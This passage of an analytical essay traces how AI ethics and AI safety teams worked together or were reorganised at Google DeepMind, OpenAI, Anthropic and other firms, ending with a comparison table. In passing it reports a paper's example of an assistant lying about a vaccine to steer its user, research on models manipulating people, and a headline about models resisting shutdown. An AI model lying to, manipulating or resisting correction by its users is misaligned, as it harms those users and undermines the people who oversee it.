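Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh do not recommend merging the communities. They write that separate lines of inquiry can be valuable and that a forced synthesis might dilute them. They did not study workplaces, which they leave to sociologists and anthropologists. Kasirzadeh does have first-hand knowledge of one, because she also works at Google DeepMind.

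Safety does not seem to have replaced ethics in research generally, judging by Silva and Oduro's figures for ten conferences. Safety's share of papers grew from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking that of ethics. But ethics kept a share of between 5% and 7% throughout, and the number of ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213.

Safety research paid little attention to the main concerns of ethics research. About 11% of safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Part of this gap exists because Silva and Oduro deliberately defined safety narrowly and counted most work on social bias as ethics. Still, the gap suggests that a company that replaced its ethics researchers with typical safety researchers would get different work.

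### Joint work at Google DeepMind

In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Weidinger, Rauh and 11 colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to create a method that both the ethics and safety traditions could use. They argued that the old separation between the two was breaking down because the same models now created both kinds of risk on increasingly similar timescales.

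The paper's method has three layers. For invented medical advice, for example, a capability test measures how often a model produces it. A study of human interaction tests whether people believe the advice and act on it. Research on systemic impact examines whether false advice on a large scale makes people trust doctors less. Safety researchers had mostly worked on the capability layer, while ethics researchers had long insisted that the harm depends on who uses a system and where. The paper's list of harms includes both stereotyped pictures and instructions for making a biological weapon.

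Weidinger and colleagues also recommended that evaluation teams be separate from a model's developers and have enough staff and computing power, and that some tests be kept secret from the developers. Otherwise a developer could improve a model's score on a known test without making the model much safer. Six months later Google moved more responsibility researchers closer to the models' developers. Evaluators can work near developers and remain separate if they report to a different manager, but Google did not say that it had arranged this.

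*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), a paper on AI systems that plan and act for their users, had many more authors, 57 in total. Thirty-five gave Google DeepMind as their affiliation, 16 gave Google Research and one gave Jigsaw, another Google unit. The other five gave only affiliations outside Google. The Google authors included Helen King, whose responsibility team Google later moved to global affairs, and James Manyika, who oversaw Google Research.

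The safety chapter was a joint effort. Zachary Kenton and Victoria Krakovna, who had both published on how AI systems exploit badly specified goals, wrote it with Verena Rieser and two of the paper's lead authors, Geoff Keeling and Iason Gabriel. In one of their examples, an assistant learns to book meetings in restaurants because its user likes them. When a pandemic begins, the user wants to stay at home, but the assistant lies about a vaccine to get him to a restaurant. The example would be familiar to alignment researchers as a goal that no longer fits the circumstances and to ethicists as manipulation.

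The paper also defines alignment as a relationship between the assistant, its user, its developer and society. This adds the ethicists' question about whose interests count to the engineers' question about whether the assistant follows its instructions. Other parts of the paper are less collaborative and divide the work conventionally. The safety chapter concentrates on accidents and refers readers to other chapters for inequality and unemployment.

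The paper appeared in April 2024, the same month Google moved its Responsible AI teams from Google Research to Google DeepMind, so its authors must have done nearly all the work while they belonged to two organisations. They evidently did not need the merger to cooperate, although it may have made later projects easier.

OpenAI also did joint work before its main reorganisations. Strauss and colleagues cite a 2022 article on the misuse of language models whose authors included Miles Brundage, who later led AGI Readiness, and Jan Leike, who later helped lead Superalignment. They think OpenAI's research has since shifted towards existential risk and profitable uses, and name DeepMind's sociotechnical research as one of the exceptions among companies.

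### From research on manipulation to a safety rule

Manipulation is the clearest example of a subject that both ethics and safety staff at Google DeepMind worked on and that the company wrote into its rules. Gabriel and colleagues had devoted a chapter to how assistants might influence people through persuasion, deception or exploitation. In September 2025 the company added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets thresholds for dangerous abilities. Google DeepMind (2025) said the threshold built on its research into what drives manipulation by generative AI.

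King (responsibility), Anca Dragan (AI safety and alignment) and John Flynn (security and privacy) wrote the announcement together, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. Leaders from both sides therefore publicly supported the same rule, though their joint authorship doesn't show who did the research.

The company also changed how it tested for this danger. A representative told Axios that the new tests included human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports nine experiments on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants talked to a model, and others only read information cards. The researchers counted how often the model used manipulative techniques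 and measured how far people's beliefs or behaviour changed. By comparison, Silva and Oduro found that about 1% of safety papers used studies of people.

Google DeepMind took a subject that ethics researchers had studied and a method that looks beyond the model, and connected both to a formal safety threshold, which is fairly good evidence that ethics and safety staff cooperated. Google DeepMind (2026) explicitly connected the experiments to the threshold.

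The subject also narrowed in the process. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. A shopping assistant that pressures lonely customers into buying things they can't afford would probably fall below it. The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* lists harmful manipulation under misuse, beside weapons and cyberattacks. Ethics research therefore influenced the rules, but only for the part of the problem that fitted the safety team's categories.

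It is also unclear who could use the threshold to stop a launch. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, in the newsletter frontierrisk, called the new governance section thin and noted that the company still relied on its own judgement. Google moved King's team out of the laboratory less than a year after she and Dragan signed the announcement. Continued joint experiments on manipulation would show that the partnership did not depend on a shared department.

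A company's safety rules can give ethics staff a more direct role without requiring them to join a safety team. Silva and Oduro report that most safety frameworks have no trigger for discrimination, but that NVIDIA's covers large-scale unlawful discrimination and requires an independent AI ethics committee to review such cases.

### Whom people blame

People in both traditions have given reasons to expect safety to absorb ethics. Silva and Oduro argue that safety has overshadowed ethics because leading figures in safety decide which harms count as catastrophic, and they rarely include racism. They quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who, when asked about the risks Timnit Gebru had described, said that being replaced by more intelligent machines was "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said that after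 extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter".

Ethics staff would have reason to worry if a manager with these views controlled a shared budget. Tegmark's point is true, but how to spend the next million dollars also depends on how likely each harm is and how much the money would reduce it. Gabriel and colleagues took this approach in their safety chapter, writing that "concern for long-term risks does not need to distract from more immediate risks". They added that training models on human feedback, which researchers had developed partly with long-term problems in mind, already reduces harmful answers.

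Some staff have spoken well of working together. Esin Durmus described working closely with safety colleagues at Anthropic, and Marian Croak hoped that Google's 2021 merger would make arguments more diplomatic. An engineer who worked on ethical AI at Google was less hopeful because executives could still block or dismiss critics.

Other complaints about silencing concern executives and their advisers. Gebru blamed Google's managers, and Nicholas Carlini, who had studied how models leak private data, blamed its lawyers. At OpenAI, Daniel Kokotajlo complained about communications and lobbying staff, and the economist Tom Cunningham complained about pressure to become an advocacy arm. None of them said the other research tradition had suppressed their work. These accounts are the best testimony for the view that management absorbed both groups, though former employees who left in anger are not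 a representative sample.

### The hypotheses and the company cases

| Case | Budget | Leadership | Topics | Joint work | Outcome the evidence favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2021 | Not public; ethics staff grew | Engineering executive | Ethics research continued under closer review | None expected; no known alignment group in the merger | Management control of ethics staff |
| Microsoft, 2022–2023 | Not public; responsible-AI staff grew | Product and policy executives | More testing, less help for designers | No evidence | Product teams absorbed much of the ethics team |
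| Twitter, 2022 | Nearly all jobs cut | Not applicable | Audits could hardly continue | None | Dismantling; no test of the hypotheses |
| Meta, 2023 | Not public | Product and infrastructure managers | Unknown after the transfer | No evidence | Absorption by product groups, but unproven |
| Google DeepMind, April 2024 to August 2026 | Not public | Head of the laboratory | Manipulation entered the safety rules | Announcement signed by both sides | Some cooperation, partly on safety's terms |
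| Google, from September 2026 | Company promised no cut in computing or staff | Responsibility team under global affairs | Too early to tell | No evidence yet | Undecided; policy management has more control |
| OpenAI, 2024–2026 | One safety team reportedly never got its promised computing power | Research vice president with an alignment background | Technical safety continued; only dedicated ethicist not replaced | Some in 2022; none known from the 2026 merger | Management control, with ethics weaker than safety |
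| Anthropic, before March 2026 | Not public | Separate team leaders | Societal-impacts team mostly chose its own | Clio and election testing | Cooperation without a merger |
| Anthropic Institute, from March 2026 | Not public | Co-founder with a policy background | Plans include both agendas | No evidence yet | Undecided |

The budget column has the most gaps, although budgets would be the most useful evidence. A company can keep an ethics team's name, leader and research plan while giving its computing time to someone else. The cases at Google DeepMind and Anthropic show that people cooperated on particular projects, but without budget figures they don't show that the two groups had equal power.

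The strongest evidence of cooperation comes from Anthropic, where the societal-impacts team designed Clio for its own research, and safety staff later used it to find misuse. The teams were separate at the time. Anthropic also began as a safety company and hired social scientists early, so it is hard to say whether another company could get the same result by copying its structure.

There is no documented case of alignment managers taking over an ethics budget or filling an ethics team's posts. At Microsoft and Meta, the ethics specialists who stayed went mainly to product groups. Parts of the record do fit the idea that safety absorbed ethics. Google DeepMind put manipulation into a safety category, and OpenAI kept large safety teams after its only ethicist left.

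Management control explains more of the cases, but "absorption" is too strong a word for what happened to safety at OpenAI. In October 2026 the company shelved a launch of its Astra model after the model failed safety tests, so safety work could still change an important decision. Google held back Imagen in 2022 partly because of the stereotypes in its pictures, but in the cases since the mergers, no company is known to have stopped a launch over an ethics objection. Ethics staff may have won changes earlier in development, which outsiders would rarely hear about.
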